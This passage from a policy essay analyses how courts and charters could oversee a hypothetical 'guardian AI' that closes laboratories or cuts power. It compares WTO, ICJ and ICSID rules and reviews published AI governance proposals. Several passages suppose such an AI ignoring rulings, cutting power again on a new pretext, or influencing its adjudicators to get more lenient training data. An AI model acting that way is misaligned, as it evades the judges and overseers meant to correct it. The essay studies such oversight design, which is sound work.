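to fall below three members, whereas the Appellate Body took 27 months.

Holdover, which keeps judges in office until they are replaced, can let them stay well past their terms. Ganna Yudkivska, the Ukrainian judge at the European Court of Human Rights, served about three years beyond her nine-year term while her government was slow to supply an acceptable list of successors. Holdover also gives a government that likes the present judges a reason to block appointments, since it can keep them by objecting to every successor. The rules therefore need to provide for a default appointment, perhaps six months after a term ends.

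A reserve list would make it quick to fill empty seats. ICSID's chairman already has to choose from a standing panel of arbitrators, and the International Court of Justice picks two judges a year as substitutes for its five-member chamber for fast cases. Members of a dispute body could approve thirty names before anyone switched the guardian AI on, when nobody knew which cases were coming. But lists go out of date, and a sponsor who could spot sympathetic candidates could fill one with them early.

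States can also disable a court by withholding its funding. The ICJ's statute forbids cutting a judge's salary during her term, and ICSID's budget needs the votes of two thirds of its members, so no single state can block it. A dispute body's sponsors could go further and pay ten years' costs in advance into a fund that neither they nor the AI controlled. Nobody could then use the budget to make the body spend less, but that drawback seems small.

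The best objection to these rules is that parties will try to control the appointing office instead. ICSID's chairman is the head of the World Bank, who is by custom an American nominee. A sponsor strong enough to run a guardian AI could surely pressure an official in The Hague. The charter could name a second office to make the appointment if the first failed to act, and require a draw by lot from the reserve list if the second failed too. A lottery may pick a mediocre judge, but nobody can influence its choice with threats.

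### Appeals that expire

At the WTO, an appeal suspends a ruling until the appeal is over, so a losing party can block a ruling by appealing when no bench exists to hear the case. This is known as an appeal into the void. To prevent it, a dispute body's charter should reverse the WTO's default. A ruling would bind from the day the judges issued it, unless an appeal bench overturned it. An appeal would lapse if no bench took it up within 60 days.

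ICSID comes close to this. Its awards bind both sides immediately, and a party that wants one annulled has 120 days to apply (longer if it discovers corruption). But if the party asks in its application for the award to be suspended, the suspension is automatic until the review committee rules on that request. This does little harm at ICSID, because the chairman must appoint the committee "forthwith". At a tribunal where one party could block the committee, the same rule would again allow an appeal into the void, and the award could stay suspended indefinitely.

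The lapse rule lets some mistakes stand. Suppose a guardian AI loses 100 cases while the appeal bench is empty, and the first judges got 15 of them wrong. The WTO's rule would suspend all 100 rulings, including the 85 correct ones, while the lapse rule would enforce all 100, including the 15 wrong ones. The lapse rule does less damage unless enforcing a wrong ruling does, on average, more than about 5.7 times (85/15) as much harm as leaving a correct one unenforced.

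That ratio seems unlikely for an ordinary power cut but is easily possible for a laboratory that might hold a pandemic virus. The first panel could therefore suspend its own ruling for up to 30 days if the AI showed that obeying it might do irreversible harm, which would leave time to seat an appeal bench. If the bench is still empty on day 31, the danger will remain, so the founders have to decide in advance which risk they would rather run.

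Whoever wins the first round now gains if the appeal bench is empty. Blocking appointments to the bench is risky, because nobody can be sure before a ruling who will win. But if the AI usually wins the first round, its sponsors might gladly take that risk.

### Giving someone else the switch

The United States could ignore the Nicaragua judgment because nobody else could carry it out. A guardian AI could likewise ignore a dispute body's rulings unless its designers gave someone else control of the locks or made each closure expire automatically.

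An outside executor might be a grid company's engineers, who would reconnect a site when the dispute body told them to. Rost argues that an override must not require more ability than the overseers have. A person can throw a switch but may not be able to rewrite the AI's code without the AI's help.

Arms control already separates the people who find a breach from those who act on it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons about AI. One case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check for secret nuclear weapons work but cannot punish anyone. After an opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the inspectors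 were still finding that Iran complied. Separating the roles stopped the inspectors from abusing their findings, but it left the response to governments with other priorities. For the same reason, the grid company's engineers should have as little discretion as possible.

The other method is to let a contested measure lapse. If a community complained, the AI's closure order would expire after, say, 45 days unless the dispute body confirmed it. The locks would stay shut only with a new approval signed by the judges. Delay would then work against the enforcer, because the AI would need working judges to keep a laboratory closed. Sponsors who were afraid of viruses would need them too.

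The dispute body also needs judges who can decide quickly. South Pacific fishing states have used panels to review members' objections to their conservation measures. Russia objected twice and Ecuador once, and each review took less than three months. But those panels made findings and recommendations about fish quotas and similar measures, not about a suspected virus.

The number of complaints could be a bigger problem for the dispute body than their difficulty. If a guardian AI's enforcement led to ten complaints a day, and a panel of three judges needed a week for each, the body would need 70 panels and 210 judges to keep up, while the International Court of Justice has 15 judges. Judges could group similar complaints together, but the founders might also have to give the AI fewer things to enforce.

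The strongest objection is that a guilty community could use up the time limit by hiding documents or refusing inspectors. The charter could pause the time limit whenever the judges found obstruction. To find it, the judges would need their own inspectors, since otherwise they would hear only from the AI and the community it accuses. ICSID tribunals can demand documents and visit the scene, unless the parties agree otherwise. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that it failed to detect a secret Soviet programme, which only defectors revealed.

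A lapse caused by vacant seats on the dispute body is harder to handle. Human inspectors could move into the laboratory as the locks open. They would be a weaker safeguard than a locked door, but better than nothing.

### Leaving the court, and leaving the rules

Governments sometimes try to leave a court's jurisdiction just before a case or just after a ruling they dislike. The United States tried to do so three days before Nicaragua sued it, and Colombia gave notice eight days after a ruling against its wishes. With a guardian AI, the operators have the most reason to do this, so the charter should end the AI's authority to enforce anything if they withdraw from the dispute body's jurisdiction.

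The judges would decide disputes about their own jurisdiction, as they do at the ICJ and ICSID, and could rule even if the operators stayed away. Under the arms treaty New START, by contrast, neither side could go to a court. Americans and Russians settled questions about the treaty in a joint commission that decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States complained in a January 2023 report that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

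Communities are in a different position because they are subject to the AI's power but don't wield it. They might be allowed to leave on a year's notice, with a survival clause that lets their citizens complain for ten more years about anything the AI did before the exit.

But it is unclear whether a community that left would still have duties under the framework. If its duties ended, anyone who wanted to make a virus could give notice and wait a year. If its duties continued after it lost the right to complain, leaving would be a punishment. It would be fairer for the duties and the right to complain to end together, so that the AI could enforce a rule only where people could challenge it. Neither could safely end for rules against pandemics, so a community could leave the minor parts of the framework but not the part that worried it most.

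Denying communities the right to leave the court has a real drawback, because some would refuse to join. Helfer argued that governments join treaties more readily when they can leave them. The operators might hesitate too. The objection from principle is stronger, because a community that never agreed to the arrangement would be subject to an enforcer and a court that other people had chosen. Giving that community the right to complain as an outsider would help, but it would not amount to consent.

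### Correcting the judges

WTO members could have overruled the Appellate Body's interpretations by a three-quarters vote, but they never did. A dispute body over an AI enforcer needs a narrower mandate than the Appellate Body had and a way to correct its rulings that members would actually use.

The judges would decide only whether the AI had acted within the framework and what must follow. They could not add rules or comment on questions they didn't need to answer. Rost suggests limiting the AI's domain to matters where people can judge it by results, which would also give the judges something to measure. A court is better suited to deciding whether a site has released a pathogen than whether the AI's forecast was reasonable, but an AI that guards against pandemics has to act on forecasts.

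Members could correct the judges by voting to change how a rule should be read in future cases. Suppose a change needs two thirds of the votes, and no party holds more than 15%. Blocking a change would take at least three parties, because two would hold at most 30% and the remaining 70% would be enough to pass it. Passing a change would take at least five.

Some security bodies vote this way. To be appointed, the IAEA's director general needs the votes of two thirds of a 35-member board and the approval of the full membership. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

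Members will also use such a vote for politics. Rost describes a European procedure that forces the Commission to reconsider a draft law if, within eight weeks, national parliaments with a third of the votes object that it should have been left to the member states. In 2012, twelve parliaments used the procedure against a draft law on the right to strike and similar action. Their objections were largely to the policy itself. The Commission withdrew the draft but insisted that its reason was a lack of support among governments.

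A majority could use corrections to target one unpopular community. Corrections should therefore apply to everyone, take effect only in later cases, and leave the outcome of the original case unchanged. A majority could still write a general rule that in practice affected only one community.

### One dispute under four sets of rules

Suppose the framework forbids training very large AI models without inspection. The guardian AI detects unusually high power use at a community's computing centre, infers that the centre is training one, and cuts off its electricity. The centre was processing hospital records and running weather forecasts. The community complains to the dispute body and wins.

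No existing tribunal could hear a case against an AI, so suppose that a state runs the AI and answers for it. Suppose also that the community is a state, that a foreign company owns the centre, and that every tribunal has jurisdiction.

| Rules | What the community or owner wins | What the losing side can do | Who restores the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | A recommendation to end the breach | Appeal to a bench with no judges | The respondent, if it chooses |
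| International Court of Justice | A final, binding judgment | Ignore it, and veto any action if it is a permanent member of the Security Council | The respondent, if it chooses |
| ICSID | Money for the owner | Seek annulment, or hide its assets | The respondent, if it chooses |
| Proposed rules | A binding order to reconnect | Appeal, with a short suspension at most | The grid company |

Under WTO rules, the respondent appeals to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case, and the centre stays without power. The community would do better without an appeal, but it could still wait about 26 months before it could ask to retaliate: two for talks, about nine from the creation of the panel to the adoption of its report, and up to 15 for compliance under the WTO's guideline. Even then, its tariffs may not matter to the state behind the AI.

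At the International Court of Justice, the respondent can't leave the court without judges by blocking appointments. Judges need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, with no veto, and if the two bodies stay deadlocked, the sitting judges can fill the seat. The court could also issue a binding order to restore the power while the case was running, perhaps within weeks. Compliance would then depend on the respondent, as it did in the Nicaragua case.

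**ICSID** would do most for the company that owns the centre. The respondent could not prevent a tribunal from sitting, and courts in other member states would have to enforce an award of damages, subject to state immunity. But during the case the arbitrators could normally only recommend restoring the power, and no foreign court would have to enforce a later order to restore it. The owner might recover $40 million while the hospital still had no records. If a local company had owned the centre, nobody could have brought the case.

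Under the proposed rules, the community complains on day 3. The operators don't name a judge, so on day 13 the appointing authority names one for them. The judges' inspectors visit the centre, and on day 38 the judges rule for the community. The grid company reconnects the centre the next day. The AI's operators appeal and ask for a suspension, but they can't show that reconnecting the centre would do irreversible harm, so the centre stays connected. If the appeal bench has no judges by day 98, the appeal lapses. If the judges had never ruled, the cut would have expired 45 days after the complaint, on day 48.

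These dates are invented and assume that everything goes well. An AI might also cut the power again on day 40 and give a different reason. To prevent this, the charter would have to require the judges' permission for a second cut at the same site unless there was new evidence. The AI would still be the first to decide whether the evidence was new.

Suppose the guardian AI had been right, and the hospital records were cover for a dangerous model that the inspectors missed. The proposed rules would have reconnected the centre in 39 days and let the training finish. The WTO's rules would have kept it disconnected during an appeal that nobody could hear, which would have been safer, though only by accident.

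### Where the rules collide

Every rule here removes somebody's veto, and a veto is sometimes the only check on a court that rules badly. If the judges repeatedly misread the framework, no single community could stop them. It would have to obey their rulings until enough others voted with it for a correction. The founders could leave each party a weaker power, such as striking two names from any list of candidates. Parties in ordinary arbitration often have a similar power, which lets them avoid a judge they can't accept without leaving the seat empty.

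Judges with protected salaries, secure funding and no chance of a second term would be hard to intimidate, but under Dunoff and Pollack's trade-off they would also be hard to hold to account. Holdover makes this worse, since a bad judge may stay on after her term ends. The ICJ's statute allows dismissal only if all the other judges agree, which protects judges from governments but also lets a bad judge stay if even one colleague is reluctant to judge her.

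The charter raises the same difficulty. If members can change it easily, they can weaken the dispute body whenever they dislike its decisions. If they can't, the founders' choices may outlast the reasons for them. A limit on computing power that made sense in the first year might cover every hospital by the tenth. Wasil and colleagues note that arms treaties have had to adapt to new technologies such as hypersonic missiles, and they expect AI agreements to need strong technical expertise to do the same. One compromise would put technical limits in an annex that members could amend by a two-thirds vote, while changes to the rules on seats, appeals and jurisdiction would need a much larger majority. Members would then have a reason to use the annex to make important changes by redefining a word.

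Even requiring a unanimous vote to close the dispute body may not protect it from its founders, because governments can share an interest in having no court. Southern Africa's presidents closed the SADC Tribunal together. The founders could require two votes several years apart, and could also make the AI's authority end on the day the body closed. The second rule would give anyone who wanted the AI's protection a reason to keep the body open, but anyone who wanted to be rid of the AI could start by attacking the body.

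## How published proposals for AI dispute bodies would fare

Published proposals for settling disputes about powerful AI range from a full treaty text to a short passage recommending the WTO as a model. The bodies discussed here would mostly judge states or companies, and nobody designed them with a guardian AI in mind. But the same three questions apply to each body: who sits on it, who carries out its rulings, and who can escape them.

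### A council of two

The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for anything above 10²². It would bind states, which would have to control the companies on their territory. The treaty would probably prohibit a guardian AI far more capable than any human institution.

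Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies that state, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical staff. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help decide it. The Council can demand more monitoring, order the accused state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

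Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they attack. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state's reply. Article XI sets none for the Council, so a dispute could move quickly for five days and then stop.

The voting rule makes this likely. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but a finding that someone broke the treaty presumably counts. Neither Article XI nor the article that sets up the Council requires an accused member to recuse itself. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, the Council could not find a violation unless the United States agreed.

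Making the accused stand aside wouldn't help much while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then be the only judge. The draft allows the Council to grow, but consensus becomes harder with each new member. If each member independently votes for a justified finding 80% of the time, two members would both agree 64% of the time (0.8²), and five would all agree only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If three votes out of five were enough, a justified finding would pass about 94% of the time.

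The draft borrows much of this machinery from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses an important default. Under the convention, a state can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Under the AI draft, the inspection happens only if every Council member approves, so a single member can block it. The convention's rule prevents that, though it has had little testing, since no state demanded such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

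Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues do allow action without consensus. The head of the technical staff can change a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. A similar rule could give provisional findings some force in disputes. However, the Council appoints and can recall the head of staff, and any Council member can veto the staff's decisions.

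The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues mention this in their commentary, but their Article XI contains no such referral. Their commentary allows the Council to pass its recommendations to the UN, including the Security Council, where the United States and China also have vetoes.

The best defence of the draft is that neither country would sign a treaty that let a court condemn it. Instead of a strong court, the draft gives each country the means to watch the other. The technical staff must pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to both governments, and both run their own intelligence operations. Cold War arms treaties relied on a similar balance. This arrangement might work between two rivals of roughly equal strength, but it offers little to a country that can't threaten either of them.

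### Force first, review later

Article XII lets any member take what the draft calls Protective Actions against a state or group that is building superintelligence, or is about to. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting state does not need the Council's permission, but it does need "credible evidence", and its response must be necessary and proportionate. It should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in an emergency.

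An attacker must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The Council then reviews the action and can use its Article XI powers against the attacker if it finds the attack unjustified. Any member can also complain under Article XI that another has misused Protective Actions.

This proposal comes closest to the sealed laboratory, because the enforcer has to justify its action only afterwards. Suppose the United States suspects that a computing centre in a smaller country is secretly training a banned model. The country replies within five days that the centre processes hospital records. The United States asks for an inspection, but China thinks the evidence is weak and the Council deadlocks. The United States then decides that its evidence is credible and destroys the centre's power supply.

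The smaller country can ask for a review, but a finding against the United States needs an American vote. The draft also tells members not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. If the country thinks the attack was not measured, it would need the same Council to rule that it wasn't.

A deadlock at the WTO helps the respondent because the winner can't lawfully retaliate, but under this draft it helps whoever is willing and able to use force. Scher and colleagues rightly concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. However, a state that attacks without a ruling normally has to defend the act under the general law on self-defence, and Article XII would give it a treaty right to cite as well.

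Leaving the treaty would make a small country's position worse. A member can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states can still take Protective Actions against it, but it can no longer complain under Article XI because only members can. A country that never joined is in the same position. Both have duties but no right to be heard, and a charter for a dispute body should avoid that combination.

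The treaty has good reason to keep its ban in force for states that leave, since a right to leave and build superintelligence would defeat it. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons. But this danger doesn't justify denying a hearing to the target of a mistaken attack. The drafters could let former members and outsiders complain about Protective Actions without weakening the ban.

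Members outside the Council also have little protection against rule changes, because the Council can amend the treaty by its own consensus and they can only make recommendations. If Washington and Beijing both found Article XI a nuisance, the two of them could repeal it, whereas Southern Africa's presidents needed the agreement of a whole region to shut their tribunal.

The draft is stronger on carrying out decisions, because chips are easier to control than armies. Its suggested methods for monitoring data centres include a switch that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify what they were doing. Scher and colleagues also describe tougher arrangements that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres. Alternatively, new chips could need regular licences from several countries, so that if one state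 left, the others could shut down its chips by not renewing the licences.

A licence of that kind would give a dispute body real leverage over a guardian AI, because the AI would need the judges' approval to keep running. But refusing the licence would be as blunt a measure as switching the AI off, and laboratories might still refuse entry.

### Rulings that go into the machine

Other writers would make rulings take effect by changing how AI systems behave, so that nobody has to enforce them afterwards. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) is an early example. It proposes that AI systems respect negative rights, which protect people from interference, as the rights to life and property do, rather than entitling them to something, such as an education. Under its unusual definition, an action respects these rights if and only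 if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does.

Most actions would never reach the adjudicators. The AI would learn from past rulings to predict which of its plans they would reject, and would drop those plans. Engineers could treat this prediction as an ordinary machine learning problem, with the rulings as the correct answers.

This could spare a dispute body much of its work. Suppose a guardian AI's actions lead to ten complaints a day, and half are justified. If the AI learned to avoid 90% of the actions behind the justified complaints, 5.5 complaints a day would remain. If each case took a panel a week, the body would need about 39 panels instead of 70. Most of the remaining complaints would be unfounded, but the body would still have to hear them to determine that.

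Defining compliance by what the adjudicators would decide means that they can't be wrong. If a powerful sponsor filled the bench with its friends, an AI that predicted their rulings perfectly would count as compliant even while it closed laboratories run by the sponsor's opponents. If the bench were empty, the AI would have to guess how judges would have ruled on new kinds of case, and nobody could correct the guess. The AI might also gain from influencing the adjudicators, since a more lenient bench would produce more lenient training data.

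Bajgar and Horenovsky limit their proposal to civilian AI, setting aside military and other security uses. A guardian AI that cuts off power to suspected weapons laboratories looks much more like a security use. The proposal is therefore better suited to everyday commercial systems than to a guardian AI.

Two years later, *Public Constitutional AI*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2024), proposed an "AI Court" to produce rulings of this sort. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and Abiri objects that a private company has no authority to choose principles for everyone. Under the proposal, the public in each country would help write the constitution through hearings and citizens' assemblies, experts and representatives would draft it, and a referendum or an elected body would approve it. Companies would then have to train their most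 powerful models on it.

Under Abiri's proposal, anyone who thought an AI system had broken a principle of the constitution could sue in the AI Court. Abiri's example is a lending system that turns down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court would decide the case and add its ruling to a public collection of precedents. Developers would train later models on the collection, and a model could cite the precedents behind a decision, which would give people something specific to challenge.

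However, the precedents would mostly shape new models. Retraining a deployed model after every court ruling against it would be slow and expensive, and Abiri cites a 2023 estimate of up to $10 million for some systems. If a guardian AI's developers trained a new version every January, a community that won its case in February might wait eleven months for the AI to learn from the ruling. Training would teach the new version not to close such a laboratory again, but somebody would still have to tell it to reopen this one.

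For companies, Abiri suggests independent audits, along with fines or legal protection for developers who train their models properly. These are ordinary tools for a national government with courts and police, but they are weaker against a company that can leave a small country's market, and Abiri accepts that some countries may lack the means to enforce the rules. The proposal has no rule on who would appoint the AI Court's judges, though Abiri says the aim is to show that such a regime is plausible, not to design it in full.

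Abiri's argument about legitimacy is a bigger problem for a guardian AI. The argument is that people accept a constitutional court largely because it speaks for a political community they belong to. Abiri criticises both Anthropic's constitution and Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, partly because they address humanity in general rather than a particular community. A dispute body over a guardian AI would have the same weakness, since it would serve communities that share almost nothing except a few rules. One answer is that a shorter list of rules needs less shared identity. People who disagree about religion and schools can probably still agree that nobody should release a virus, although they may not agree on what counts as proof.

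Later work kept the idea of training AI on law but used treaties instead of human rights and national constitutions. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that refuse to breach a treaty their state has joined, considers giving such treaties their own rules of interpretation and their own arbitrators or courts. It also lists more familiar clauses, such as sanctions and referral to the Security Council. The states that write each treaty would choose among these options, so they could create a strong tribunal or repeat the WTO's mistake.

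The agents would need somebody to settle what the treaty means. Treaties often have equally valid versions in several languages, and American courts sometimes interpret them differently than international law requires. Two states' agents could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same clause, both in good faith. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests letting independent human experts make the final decision. If one state could block the experts' appointment, each agent would have to keep using its own reading.

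A tribunal would also need somebody to hold responsible. If an AI agent broke the treaty and the law did not treat its act as the state's own, the state could deny that it had broken the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* tries to solve this problem partly with tests from the Nicaragua case. The International Court of Justice asked whether the Contras were completely dependent on the United States, or whether the United States had effective control over the operations in which they committed abuses. An AI agent should meet these tests more easily than a rebel army, because the state controls the computers the agent runs on.

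That works for an agent with one owner. If ten states ran a guardian AI together, each could say the others had been in control. If they set up an international organisation to run it, nobody could sue the organisation at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. The simplest solution is to write into the treaty who is responsible for the AI, as the article recommends for the agents it discusses.

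The article leaves open when states should be able to withdraw from such a treaty. An agent that follows the treaty does so because its state configured it to, and a state that withdraws could presumably reconfigure it. The agent's obedience therefore lasts only as long as the state's consent, unless someone else controls the configuration.

### The WTO as a model for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) looks to existing institutions for lessons and argues for a UN-centred system of AI governance that would cover governments and companies. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the project.

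According to the paper, the WTO's dispute mechanism, with its "binding arbitration", could help in designing AI dispute resolution that is transparent, impartial and enforceable. The passage does not mention that the Appellate Body had by then been paralysed for almost six years, or that governments could block rulings by appealing to it. It even lists consensus-building among the WTO's strengths, although the consensus rule allowed the United States to veto the appointment of judges.

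The World Internet Conference warns against simply copying existing institutions because AI is more complex and its risks spread further, not because the WTO's tribunal broke down. Somebody who followed this advice could carefully adapt the WTO's rules to AI and still keep the veto over appointing judges.

An AI dispute body modeled on the MPIA could use real arbitration for appeals, as the MPIA's members do, but it would bind only the operators who chose to be bound.

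### The proposals against the three levers

The draft superintelligence agreement looks worst in this comparison partly because it is the most complete. It specifies who votes and who can leave, so readers can find the faults. The other proposals leave more of these choices to whoever implements them, and a powerful party would have a say in those choices.

| Proposal | Whom it governs | Who sits | Who carries out rulings | Who can escape |
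|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | States, and companies through them | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | Member states, by sanctions or force; possibly switches in the chips | Council members can block findings; others can leave on 12 months' notice but remain open to attack |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | States that deploy AI agents | Whoever each treaty names | The agents, by refusing to breach the treaty | An open question; a state that left could reconfigure its agents |
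| Abiri's AI Court | Companies and public bodies in one country | No appointment rule | Government, by fines or loss of legal protection; developers, by training later models on rulings | Companies that leave the market |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky's adjudication system | Civilian AI systems and their developers | Whoever fills the bench also shapes the AI's training | The AI, by dropping plans it expects the adjudicators to reject | Military and security uses, which the proposal sets aside |
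| The WTO model, as the World Internet Conference presents it | States and companies | At the WTO, any member can block appeal judges | At the WTO, the losing government | At the WTO, a loser that appeals to the empty bench |
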